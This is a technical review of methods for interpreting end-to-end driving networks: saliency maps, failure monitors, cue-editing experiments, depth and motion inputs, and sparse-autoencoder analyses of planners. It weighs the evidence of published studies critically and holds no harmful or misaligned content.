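Some networks compute a heat map as part of steering. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added an attention mechanism to convolutional layers like PilotNet's. These layers reduce an 80-by-160-pixel image to a 10-by-20 grid of locations, each described by 64 numbers. For every frame, the network gives the locations weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each location's numbers by its weight and passes the results to a recurrent layer, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and helps compute the steering. A location with a weight near zero can hardly affect the steering through the current frame.

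Adding attention reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a PilotNet-style network without it.

A high attention weight does not guarantee an effect on steering, because later layers may not use what they receive. Kim and Canny expected this, since attention has to let through anything that might matter. For example, it has to let through foliage where road signs often stand, so that later layers can determine that there is no sign. They therefore added a causal filter. It scatters 500 points over the image, more densely where the weights are high, and groups neighbouring points into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time, measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes, and removes from the map any blob that makes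 no difference.

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving from three sources, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. In the Comma.ai recordings, about seven hours in total, 62% of the blobs had no effect, compared with 58% in about one hour of recordings from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. They give no figure for the other eight hours, which came from the online school Udacity. Anyone who took the unfiltered maps as explanations would have been wrong about more than half of the highlighted blobs in the first two sets.

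The filter can also make mistakes. The left and right lane lines often carry the same information, so blacking out either one may not reduce accuracy, even if the network would steer badly with both blacked out. The filter would then discard both lines. Because it looks for a loss of accuracy, it could also discard a region that had been pulling the steering the wrong way, which a safety assessor would want to find. *Attentional Bottleneck*, a later paper on a driving model with sparser attention maps, also includes examples from 2020 in which the maps miss the correct cause of the car's behaviour.

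### Sanity checks

In a more drastic check, a tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the heat map again. If the map looks much the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2018 and found that some attribution methods give similar maps for trained and untrained networks. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarises this work as showing that many maps do not change when a tester randomises the weights or the training labels.

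This is a particular problem for driving, because lane lines, kerbs and parked cars have some of the strongest edges in a road scene. A method that merely traced edges could produce a map that highlights what a sensible driver would look at. PilotNet's method fails part of the check because of its design: randomising the last three layers cannot change its map.

*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* also cites later findings that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, sometimes highlights road edges that the driving network never used. To address this, it proposes a model that produces its action and a verbal explanation together. This keeps the explanation up to date when the model changes, but the action may still not depend on the explanation, as with Alpamayo.

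Researchers still offer heat maps as evidence of what a network uses. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator, adding a loss term that pushes its feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They compared its heat maps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the maps covered an average of 30% of the boxed area, up from 9% for the original network. For both networks, only about 2% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes.

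Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report correlations of 0.12 and 0.19 between the amount of highlighting and the new network's two steering signals. Squaring the correlations shows that only 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in steering goes with the highlighting. One of the original network's correlations was stronger, at −0.22. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn take the change from negative to positive as evidence that the new network focuses on relevant cues. But steering runs from −1 to 1, so the sign shows only which steering direction goes with more highlighting. The new network did drive better, scoring 62 instead of 53 on one set of routes, which is good evidence for the training method whether or not the heat maps mean anything.

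### Heat maps as a failure alarm

A heat map could still be useful for safety if it changed recognisably before the car made a mistake. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error, and it predicted it more accurately from heat maps than from camera images.

ThirdEye, a tool by Stocco and colleagues, needs no examples of failure. It computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to one score. For this score, the group tried the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and the error in reconstructing it with a second network trained on normal maps. In the best versions, the tool takes the highest score in each one-second window and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The group set the threshold so that about 5% of windows in normal, sunny driving would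 exceed it.

ThirdEye was tested on a PilotNet-style network in the Udacity driving simulator. Of the 349 failures, about a third came from rain, fog, snow or darkness, and the rest from deliberately faulty versions of the network. With the change score, ThirdEye warned of 99% of the failures (its recall), averaged over windows one, two and three seconds ahead. Of its alarms, 44% were correct (its precision). At a false-alarm rate of 5% per second, an hour of normal driving would produce about 180 false alarms.

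These results are little evidence of whether the maps highlight the right places. According to the published formula, the change score subtracts the previous map from the current one, pixel by pixel, and averages the differences, which gives the change in average brightness. If the highlight jumped from the kerb to the sky without changing in overall brightness, the score would be zero. The reconstruction error depends on where the highlights are, but it did no better, with 96% recall and 44% precision.

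Two of ThirdEye's creators later took part in a test less favourable to ThirdEye. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used 265 failures from the earlier benchmarks and matched the windows to each simulation's actual frame rate. It compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when a camera image looks unlike the training images. It also tested ensembles, groups of networks trained from different random seeds, which raise an alarm when their members disagree about the steering.

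| Monitor | Recall, 2022 test (%) | Precision, 2022 test (%) | Recall, 2024 test (%) | Precision, 2024 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 99 | 44 | 88 | 24 |
| SelfOracle | 86 | 31 | 79 | 60 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | – | 94 | 78 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | – | 94 | 96 |

ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles. Still, it gives little reason to choose heat maps for this job. Ensembles can miss shortcuts, however, because if all the networks rely on the same misleading cue, their outputs will agree and will not trigger an alarm.

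More recent monitors tend not to use heat maps. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) describes a vision-language model that warns of failures in a lane-keeping assistant. It was right 69.8% of the time, though only in offline tests. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined monitors that use a network's internal activity directly. Each monitor's score was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the VAD planner, a monitor with access to the internal activity scored 0.868, while one that received only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924. Advani concludes that predicting failures from internal activity does not show that this activity adds anything to the visible inputs and outputs, a caution that also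 applies to heat maps.

### Where, not what

Even a heat map that passed every check would give only a location. If a kerb is highlighted, the network may be using the kerb's shape, colour or height in the image. A network that receives several frames may also be using the kerb's motion, and one with two cameras may be using its disparity between the two images. PilotNet's inputs rule out motion and disparity, but the shifting test could not separate the remaining possibilities because the kerb's shape and colour moved together.

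A heat map that highlights a lane line also does not show how precisely the line must be positioned in the image for the network to steer well. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their network drove worse than expected in its first tests on a real car because the camera was calibrated differently from the one on the training car.

Heat maps of the camera image also leave out inputs such as speed, and they show only relative influence. PilotNet's method rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, and Kim and Canny's weights always add up to 1, so some part of the image will stand out even if the image as a whole barely affects the steering. A planner that mostly copied its past motion could still produce a map with highlighted lane lines.

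A heat map can show which pixels influence the steering without showing how the network uses them. Suppose two networks each receive images from a left and a right camera. Let a and b be the kerb's horizontal position in the left and right images. One network steers by the average position, (a + b)/2, and the other by the disparity, a − b. Both depend on the same pixels, so heat maps that show only the strength of each pixel's influence would highlight the same kerb. To tell the networks apart, an engineer has to edit the images. Moving the kerb two pixels to the right in both images raises the average by 2 and leaves the disparity unchanged. Moving it one pixel right in the left image and one pixel left in the right image raises the disparity by 2 and leaves the average unchanged.

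## Experiments that remove or contradict a visual cue

The same kind of editing works on a real network, whose internal formula nobody knows. A tester leaves the trained weights alone, changes one cue in the input, and records how far the steering moves. If x is the original input, x′ is the same input with the cue changed by an amount δ, and f is the network's steering output, then the network's reliance on the cue is

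R = [f(x′) − f(x)] / δ

averaged over many images. Suppose the tester moves the lane lines 0.3 m to the right, leaves the rest of the scene in place, and the steering moves 2 degrees to the right. The reliance on lane paint is about 6.7 degrees per metre. To judge whether that is a lot, the tester can move the whole road by 0.3 m. If the steering then moves by 2.5 degrees, the paint alone produces four-fifths of the full response. Erasing a cue has no natural δ, so there the tester simply reports the change in degrees.

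### Redundant cues

Erasing cues one at a time can give the wrong answer about which cues a network uses, because a network that loses the lane lines may steer by the kerb instead. The table shows how three imaginary networks would steer on a bend that requires 10 degrees.

| Network | Paint and edge visible | Paint erased | Edge erased | Both erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the paint | 10° | 0° | 10° | 0° |
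| Uses the paint, or the edge if there is no paint | 10° | 10° | 10° | 0° |
| Follows the car ahead | 10° | 10° | 10° | 10° |

A tester who erased only one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the network with a backup, like the network that follows the car ahead, uses neither paint nor edge. The tester has to erase both cues at once to tell the two networks apart. An experiment that covers every combination of cues has a factorial design. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The interaction here is large, because erasing the paint changes the steering of the network with a backup by 10 degrees when the edge is also erased, but not at all when the edge is visible. A figure for cue reliance therefore means little without a list of the other cues that were available.

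Erasure also can't show which cue the network follows when both are present. A network that used the edge and fell back on the paint would produce the same results as one that did the reverse. To find out, the tester has to make the cues conflict, for example by moving the paint 0.3 m to the right and leaving the edge in place. The steering will shift if the network follows the paint, stay the same if it follows the edge, and shift about half as far if it averages the two.

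Each cue can be in place, displaced or erased, so two cues give 9 combinations and six give 729. A computer can edit and run that many versions of a recorded scene. But the experiment covers only the cues the tester listed, and a network that steered by something else would look unaffected in all 729 versions.

### Editing stereo pairs, video and road markings

For disparity, the tester can feed both inputs the same image, swap left and right, or change the distance between the cameras. Suppose a kerb appears 410 pixels from the edge in the left image and 400 in the right. The table gives the value that each of two simple networks would compute from these positions and then convert to steering.

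| Input | Kerb position (left, right) | Network that uses the average position | Network that uses disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pair | 410, 400 | 405 | 10 |
| Left image in both inputs | 410, 410 | 410 | 0 |
| Images swapped | 400, 410 | 405 | −10 |
| Camera spacing doubled | 415, 395 | 405 | 20 |

Feeding both inputs the same image contradicts the other cues rather than removing disparity, because zero disparity puts every object infinitely far away. Swapping the images is even less realistic, since two parallel cameras never produce negative disparities. Doubling the camera spacing is the best of these tests because real cameras could produce the input and the effect is predictable. Every disparity doubles, so an obstacle 40 m away has the disparity that the network learned to associate with 20 m. A network that relies on disparity should begin to swerve at about twice the usual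 distance.

Testing a visual motion cue requires changing the sequence of frames. Chi and Mu's network, for example, takes clips of 15 frames. A tester could copy the newest frame into all 15 places, which removes the motion but keeps the current view of the road. Taking every second frame from a longer recording doubles the motion between frames and halves the apparent time to contact. Shuffling the 14 earlier frames keeps the same pictures but destroys any consistent motion. Reversing a clip puts the oldest view of the road in the newest place, which may itself change the steering. With a recording, the tester can avoid this by playing later frames backwards and stopping at the current one. The tester also has to hold the network's speed, torque and wheel-angle inputs at their recorded values, and clear its memory between clips.

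Another drawback of freezing the clip is that it removes two motion cues at once. One is the outward spread of the image, which shows how fast the car is approaching something. The other is the sideways slide of the whole view when the car turns, from which a network can infer its recent steering and copy it. If freezing changes the steering, the network may have been using either cue. The tester can separate them by shifting the earlier frames sideways in growing steps, which imitates a turn that the car didn't make and hardly affects the spread.

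Edits to lane paint and road edges need to follow perspective. A line that moves sideways by Δ metres on the road moves by fΔ/Z pixels in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance in metres. With f = 1,000 pixels and Δ = 0.3 m, the line moves 30 pixels at 10 m and 10 pixels at 30 m. Moving everything by the same number of pixels, as in the PilotNet shifting test, looks more like turning the camera. To erase a line, the tester can fill the gap with nearby asphalt, but this may leave a smooth strip that still marks the line's position. A simulator can avoid this problem by drawing the road without paint.

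### How depth networks judge distance

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) describes a careful experiment of this kind, though on estimating distance rather than steering. It examines how four published networks, which estimate the distance of everything in a single image, judge the distance to a car. A network could use the car's apparent size: if cars are about H metres tall and this one is h pixels tall, its distance is fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. It could also use the point where the car's tyres meet the road, because on flat ground a point lower in the image is closer.

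The two cues, size and vertical position, agree in ordinary images, so van Dijk and de Croon made images in which they did not. They cut cars and other objects out of pictures from KITTI, a dataset of recorded driving, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI pictures. They then imitated distances up to three times the original, in steps of a tenth of the original. At twice the distance, a real car is half as tall in the image and meets the road half as far below the horizon. They changed both properties in one set of images, only the position in another, and only the size in a third. Together with the unchanged starting image, these sets make a two-by-two factorial design at each distance. The researchers read the estimated distance from the flat front or rear of the car, because the car's apparent length could have distorted an average over the whole vehicle.

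When both cues changed, three of the networks tracked the distance well and one overestimated it. All four still gave roughly the right distance when only the position changed, but their estimates did not change when only the size did. The networks evidently relied on position, though size had some influence, since the estimates became less accurate when the two cues disagreed. A half-sized car at the same position could be a toy car at the original distance, so the networks' estimates were physically possible, but they did not use the fact that real cars are all about the same size.

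Relying on position works only if the network accounts for where the camera is pointing. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate tilting the camera by 2 to 3 degrees. All four networks detected the tilt but underestimated it, and their distance estimates for obstacles shifted. In unedited images, the horizon implied by the MonoDepth network moved an average of only 0.6 pixels for each pixel the real horizon moved. Ordinary KITTI scores would hardly reveal these errors, because KITTI's camera was bolted to the car and tilted only slightly.

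MonoDepth also failed to detect a fridge and a dog that the researchers had pasted onto the road, and its depth map showed flat asphalt in their place. The researchers suspected that detection depended on the dark shadow found under nearly every car, so they drew a simple shape on 60 backgrounds and varied the thickness and brightness of its bottom edge. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge with similar contrast to the road did not, so the edge had to be dark, not just strong. When the researchers put a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

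Such results are specific to the network tested. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats some of the tests on DPT, a network with a newer design called a transformer. DPT still used the point of contact with the road, but it relied on it less than MonoDepth did, and the size of the car also contributed to its estimates. It coped better with camera tilt and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow. These differences may come from DPT's training data rather than its design, because it had also trained on a larger collection of images from many different cameras. Either way, a developer who replaces or retrains a network has to test again which cues it uses.

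Testing whether a network can recognise a cue is easier than removing or contradicting the cue, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the cue to estimate distance. *DepthCues* (2024) tests 20 vision models for information about six depth cues, including perspective. A specialised depth network performs best overall, which the paper treats only as a sign that the network may use the cues. The paper does not edit a cue and check whether the estimated distance changes.

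### Steering networks that receive motion or depth

Researchers have usually studied how motion and depth cues affect steering by training separate networks with and without them. Several of these studies use event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel as they happen instead of full images at fixed intervals. A stationary event camera records many events from moving edges but almost none from a parked car.

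Maqueda, Loquercio and colleagues (2018), in *Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars*, used recordings from a camera whose pixels capture both events and ordinary grey frames. They combined the events from each 50-millisecond interval into an image, then trained the same network design separately on grey frames, differences between successive frames, and event images. The table gives explained variance, 1 − Var(error)/Var(steering), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a network that always makes the same prediction.

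| Recordings | Grey frames | Frame differences | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.449 | 0.653 | 0.728 |
| Sunny day | 0.383 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Evening | 0.360 | 0.418 | 0.602 |
| Night | 0.418 | 0.621 | 0.753 |

In the sunny recordings, frame differences did almost as well as events, so most of the gain there came from showing the network what had changed, not from using an event camera. Maqueda and colleagues suggest that the network exploits the traces that moving edges leave in the image. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't alter the traces to see whether the steering changed. An event camera also works better in glare and darkness. Subtracting one frame from another can also make lane paint easier to pick out. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a steering network that uses inputs of this sort partly because they highlight moving parts "like lane markings". A network could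 therefore score better with events or frame differences and still steer by the shape of the lane lines.

Hu, Binas and colleagues (2020), in *DDD20 End-to-End Event Camera Driving Dataset*, found the opposite order. Their network explained 0.77 of the variance with grey frames, 0.67 with events and 0.88 with both. They put Maqueda and colleagues' overall figure for grey frames at 0.40. The two groups used different recordings, networks and data splits. Maqueda and colleagues alternated 40 seconds of training data with 20 seconds of test data, while Hu and colleagues tested on the last 30% of each recording. The results are so sensitive to the set-up that neither study settles which input is better for steering.

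Hu and colleagues' figures show how much the inputs overlap. A network given events alone reaches an explained variance of 0.67, but removing events from the combined network's input and retraining lowers explained variance by only 0.12 (before rounding). A retraining study that reported only the drop from both inputs to one would therefore badly understate how much steering information the removed input carries.

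Other studies calculate optical flow from ordinary video and give it to the network as an image. In *Two-stream Convolutional Networks for End-to-end Learning of Self-driving Cars*, Fernandez (2018) trained two network designs on camera images and, separately, on flow alone. With flow, the steering error fell from 20.55 to 14.21 degrees for a PilotNet-style network and from 17.76 to 12.58 degrees for a larger one. The steering became no smoother, and Fernandez inferred that the networks were learning only spatial features from the flow image, as they would from a picture of the scene. A combined network that received both images and flow had an error of 12.52 degrees, almost the same as the larger network's with flow alone. Its steering was smoother, but this may not be due to the combined inputs, because it had also been trained to predict the previous steering angle.

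*Optical Flow Matters* (Makiyeh, Bastourous and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gains, with a 31% lower steering error when optical flow is added to camera images. That figure matches the fall in mean absolute error from 0.81 to 0.56. The mean squared error fell by about 55%, from 3.68 to 1.64. The improvement appeared in all ten test splits of the data, and two other network designs improved even more. Adding estimated depth instead of flow raised the mean absolute error slightly, to between 0.87 and 0.91. The group attributes this to the similarity between the depth maps and the images they were computed from.

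These results show that flow helps a network that receives it as an input, but not that a network given only images extracts flow itself. If anything, they suggest that it does so badly. The image-only version made much larger errors, even though it could in principle have worked out the motion from the 16-frame sequences it received. A likely reason is that it condensed each frame into 32 numbers before comparing frames, which could easily lose small movements of image points.

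Part of the gain may also come from copying the driver. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car travelling at 15 m/s turns by 0.015 radians in a tenth of a second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this shifts distant scenery about 15 pixels sideways, while on a straight road the scenery does not shift. Flow therefore comes close to revealing the driver's current steering, which is what the network has to predict. When the network itself is driving, flow shows only how it has just steered. The event-camera and flow studies all scored predictions against recordings, so they can't show how much of the advantage would remain on the road.

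In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) let their networks drive a one-tenth-scale car on indoor tracks marked out with pipes. The car's camera also measured depth, the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. They trained 20 designs on 60% of about 100,000 recorded frames and put the most promising ones on a test track. The image-only networks crashed, while four that also received depth completed five laps in a row. The design with the lowest error on recordings was not among the four. When they added random noise to the input, only one of the four kept going, including at two stronger noise levels. That network combined image and depth in its first layer.

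Clement and colleagues conclude that depth is crucial. The laps are good evidence that depth is useful for this car and track. But the camera had already converted disparity into distance, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn to compare two images. It also doesn't measure how strongly the successful networks relied on depth. They could have measured this by editing a trained network's depth input so that a wall appeared 20 cm closer, leaving the colour image unchanged, and recording the change in steering.

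None of these five steering studies changed only the motion cues or only the depth cues reaching a trained network and measured how much the steering changed. Net-Scale Technologies came closer in 2004, when it built scenes that its robot could handle only with 3-D information. Li and colleagues completely blanked out a trained planner's images, which removed every visual cue at once.

### Ruling out unfamiliarity

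Even a direct test that edits the image can be ambiguous, because the edited image differs from the training images and the network may respond erratically to it. If erasing the lane lines changes the steering by 3 degrees, the network may have been following the lines, or it may be reacting to the smooth patches left in their place.

One control is to make the same kind of edit without putting the cues in conflict. In van Dijk and de Croon's experiment, the images in which size and position changed together were also pasted composites, and most of the networks handled them correctly, so pasting alone can't explain why the same networks failed to respond to size. For a steering network, the tester could use the editing software to move the paint and the road edge together. If the network steers as it would for a car that was really off-centre, the editing probably doesn't explain its response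 to images in which the two cues conflict.

Another control is a distortion of equal strength that shouldn't affect the steering, such as erasing patches of plain asphalt with the same area as the lane lines. If that moves the steering by 2.5 degrees, only half a degree of the original 3 is specific to the paint. Equal strength is hard to define, because two edits can change the same number of pixels by the same amount and still differ greatly in how unusual they make the image for the network. A monitor such as SelfOracle, which scores how much an image differs from the training images, could help to match the edits.

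Moving the lane lines by different amounts in both directions gives stronger evidence, because an unfamiliar image alone gives no reason to expect steering in a particular direction. A network that follows the paint should steer further right as the lines move further right, and left when they move left. The effect of an editing flaw on steering might also grow with the displacement, but it would be unlikely to reverse when the displacement does. The test should include small displacements, such as 5 or 10 cm, because they look much like ordinary variation in a car's position.

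The tester can avoid editing by looking for conflicts that occur naturally. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that judge which of two objects is closer. It uses a depth sensor to establish the true order and measures each object's size and height in the image. A pair counts as a conflict if one of these cues makes the farther object appear closer. The study also adjusts objects in computer-drawn scenes until the measured pixels show the intended conflict, because perspective can cancel the intended effect of a change to the scene.

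A similar search for steering would calculate one path from the lane paint and another from the road edge in every recorded frame, and keep the frames where the two differ. Some would show roadworks where both old and new lines are visible. These images are real, but roadworks also bring cones, barriers and slow traffic, any of which might affect the steering. Rare scenes may also be unfamiliar to the network. Results from natural conflicts are therefore most convincing when they agree with those from graded edits.

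Retraining without the cue removes the unfamiliarity, because images without lane lines then match the network's training images. But like Net-Scale Technologies' one-camera network, the retrained network shows only how well a network can steer without the cue. It may follow the kerb and score nearly as well as the original, even if the original would leave the road as soon as the lines disappeared. A compromise is to include some edited images in the training set, so that erased and displaced lines become familiar. This also produces a new network, which probably relies less on the lines, so the tester has to run the experiment on the version that will control the car.

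## Evidence from inside the network

Editing the input can only test cues that someone has thought of. Examining the network's internal activity might reveal others, because any information from the image must pass through that activity before it can affect the steering. But the activity is a long list of numbers, and few of them have only one meaning. The same number may be high both at red lights and on left-hand bends, because networks often store more concepts than they have numbers.

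### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a few active features at a time, so that people can inspect them. Engineers run the trained driving network on many scenes and record the activity x at one layer. For each scene, the autoencoder computes a strength z for every feature, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activity by adding up the features' directions:

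x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a learned vector with as many entries as x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ while the driving network's weights stay fixed. Because the autoencoder can use only k features per scene, it reconstructs x best when each feature captures a pattern that recurs in many scenes. Training does not require these patterns to make sense to a person.

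People name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. If nearly all of these scenes show a car close ahead, they may call it a "car ahead" feature. The name is a guess, because the scenes may also share something else, such as a junction or a low speed. Engineers can instead start from a known quantity, such as the car's speed, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict it from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but later layers may not use it.

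An intervention tests whether the network uses a feature. The engineer strengthens the feature or sets it to zero, rebuilds the layer's activity, runs the remaining layers and records how the planned path changes. This shows how the feature affects the driving, and editing the image can show what in the scene affects the feature. If turning a green light red strengthens a feature, and strengthening that feature makes the car brake, the feature probably carries part of the network's response to the light.

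### A planner with one camera

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues combined the two tests in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They trained a small planner on 250,000 samples from a Waymo driving dataset. The planner receives one front-camera image, a route command (left, straight or right) and four seconds of motion history. The command and motion history enter through a list of 384 numbers called the query, which four successive blocks of the network update with information from the image. The planner then turns the query into 50 candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Its average error over five seconds was 1.40 m, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 m of three comparable planners.

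The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features, at most 24 of them active at once, on the query after each block. For the final block, they grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy. This is a useful check that the autoencoder kept the command, but it provides little evidence about vision, because the planner receives both the command and the vehicle's speed as inputs.

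To measure what the image contributes, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at a steady 5.96 m/s. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs.

| Source of variation | Share of feature variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1 |
| Motion history | 24.0 |
| Image | 14.3 |
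| Command and motion history together | 16.9 |
| Image and command together | 7.2 |
| Image and motion history together | 6.9 |
| All three together | 4.4 |

The last four rows are interactions. For instance, a side road on the left may affect the features only when the command is to turn left. The rows that involve the image add up to 32.8%, so the features contain more than a copy of the command and the motion history.

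The 14% and 33% figures do not measure how much of the steering the image determines, because a feature that varies little can still control the steering. Suppose one feature is 0 or 10 depending on the route command, and another is 0 or 1 depending on the car's position in the lane. If each feature takes its two values equally often, the variances are 25 and 0.25, so the command accounts for 99% of the total variance even though the steering may depend entirely on the lane-position feature.

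The shares also depend on the inputs the group chose. Motion history looks important because a stationary car is very different from one moving at 5.96 m/s. Histories of 5.5 and 6 m/s would probably have produced a much smaller share from the same planner. The planner also uses the measured speed directly to calculate its candidate paths, so speed can affect the path without passing through the features. Dividing up the variance of the chosen path's curvature would have come closer to the steering decision, though only for the input combinations the group tested.

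### Traffic lights, stop signs and braking

A vision-language model looked at 1,000 scenes and proposed a suitable image edit for 615 of them. An image editor then turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs, and made 136 edits of other kinds. The route command and motion history stayed the same. In one published example, a red light changed the path from driving on to a full stop, and in another, a new stop sign shortened the path. Some edits went wrong. The editor warped one scene and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign. In another scene, a clearly visible new stop sign shortened the path only slightly.

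Gagvani and colleagues then strengthened the features that had responded most to the added stop signs, added pedestrians and lights turned red. Strengthening a feature should increase braking if the feature had become stronger when the light turned red, and reduce braking if it had become weaker. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of the interventions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's visual response and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. These results are weak evidence that the features that respond to these visual changes are the ones that cause braking.

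Some individual features had more dependable effects. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes the group tried, and strengthening feature 326 shifted the end of the path sideways in the same direction in 95% of its scenes. For curvature, the measure closest to steering, Gagvani and colleagues checked whether features that are normally active on more curved paths also make the path more curved when strengthened. The directions agreed for only 40.3% of features, with a correlation of −0.289, so a feature's normal association with curvature is a poor guide to its effect on curvature. They attribute the mismatch to curvature being numerically sensitive.

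None of the edits moved a lane line or a kerb, so the study does not show which visual cue controls the planner's steering. It was also entirely open-loop, so it does not show how the planner would respond to its own extra braking. The results come from one small planner designed to take in the command and the motion history in one place, so these inputs are easier to trace than in most current designs.

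### Separate scores for separate risks

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two planners built by other groups, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS is convenient for this work because it predicts several scores for each candidate path, including scores for making progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. An engineer can therefore ask which features influence the traffic-light score, as well as which influence the final choice.

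They placed an autoencoder just before the scoring stage. To estimate a feature's influence on a score, they multiplied the score's sensitivity to the feature by the feature's distance from its average value. This estimate holds only for small changes, so they then set the most promising features to their average values one at a time and recalculated the scores.

A group of "car ahead" features influenced all the scores. Their influence on the collision scores grew, as it should, for candidate paths likely to hit the car in front. But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction, so the planner had learned to associate the two. This looks like a shortcut that a developer could easily have missed. To find out whether it is dangerous, the developer would have to test the planner on a red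 light with no car ahead and on a green light with a moving car ahead. On the benchmark they used, NAVSIM, the planner scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image left the features unchanged, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. An approaching car visible only in the rear camera would therefore not affect a lane change. The result is clear partly because it hardly depends on the autoencoder, since the same test would work on the planned path without one. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest either dropping the camera or training the planner so that it uses the images. They suspect that other planners trained on NAVSIM also do not use the rear camera, but did not test this.

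They then set three GTRS features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it lowered several scores and the other two because those correlated closely with it.

| NAVSIM measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder | With three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
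| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the original planner's 0.524, an impressive result for a change that required no retraining. But Motzkus and Bernhard chose the features for their influence on the scores, so the improvement doesn't show what the features represent. A car that makes less progress also has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Suppressing other sets of three features that reduce progress by the same amount would show whether the improvement was specific to these three.

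### What the features leave out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the network's activity perfectly. The actual activity is x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and ε is the reconstruction error, which no feature describes. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how much variance different autoencoders reproduced and how well GTRS drove when it used the rebuilt activity.

| Number of features (active at once) | Variance reproduced (%) | Overall score |
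|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | 0.524 |
| 128 (32) | 98.1 | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (64) | 99.0 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 (128) | 99.2 | 0.552 |

Motzkus and Bernhard used the version with 256 features, which reproduced the most variance of the four but still lowered the score by about 5%, while a version that reproduced slightly less variance raised it. The fraction of a percent that isn't reproduced affects which path the planner chooses, and whether the effect will be good or bad can't be predicted from its size. If the car's exact position in its lane accounted for only 0.3% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduced 99.5% could lose it completely. Gagvani and colleagues don't report a reconstruction error for their autoencoder.

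Many features also have no name. The four groups in the Waymo study contain 161 of the 384 features, and the groups' labels describe only the route and the speed. Motzkus and Bernhard write that naming every feature is generally not feasible. They found several "car ahead" features that responded differently to the car's distance, type and colour and seemed to carry partly the same information. As with redundant cues, suppressing one feature may not change the path because another, perhaps unnamed, takes its place.

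### Models that state their reasons

Some driving models write down reasons for their actions, but these reasons don't replace evidence from inside the network. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, writes a short explanation and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA added written reasons to 700,000 video segments. Human labellers watched the two seconds before a decision and marked whatever might matter. They then saw what the driver did and wrote a reason using only what they had marked. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data in a similar way. Neither the labellers nor the language models knew why the driver had acted, so a network that imitates their sentences learns to write plausible reasons.

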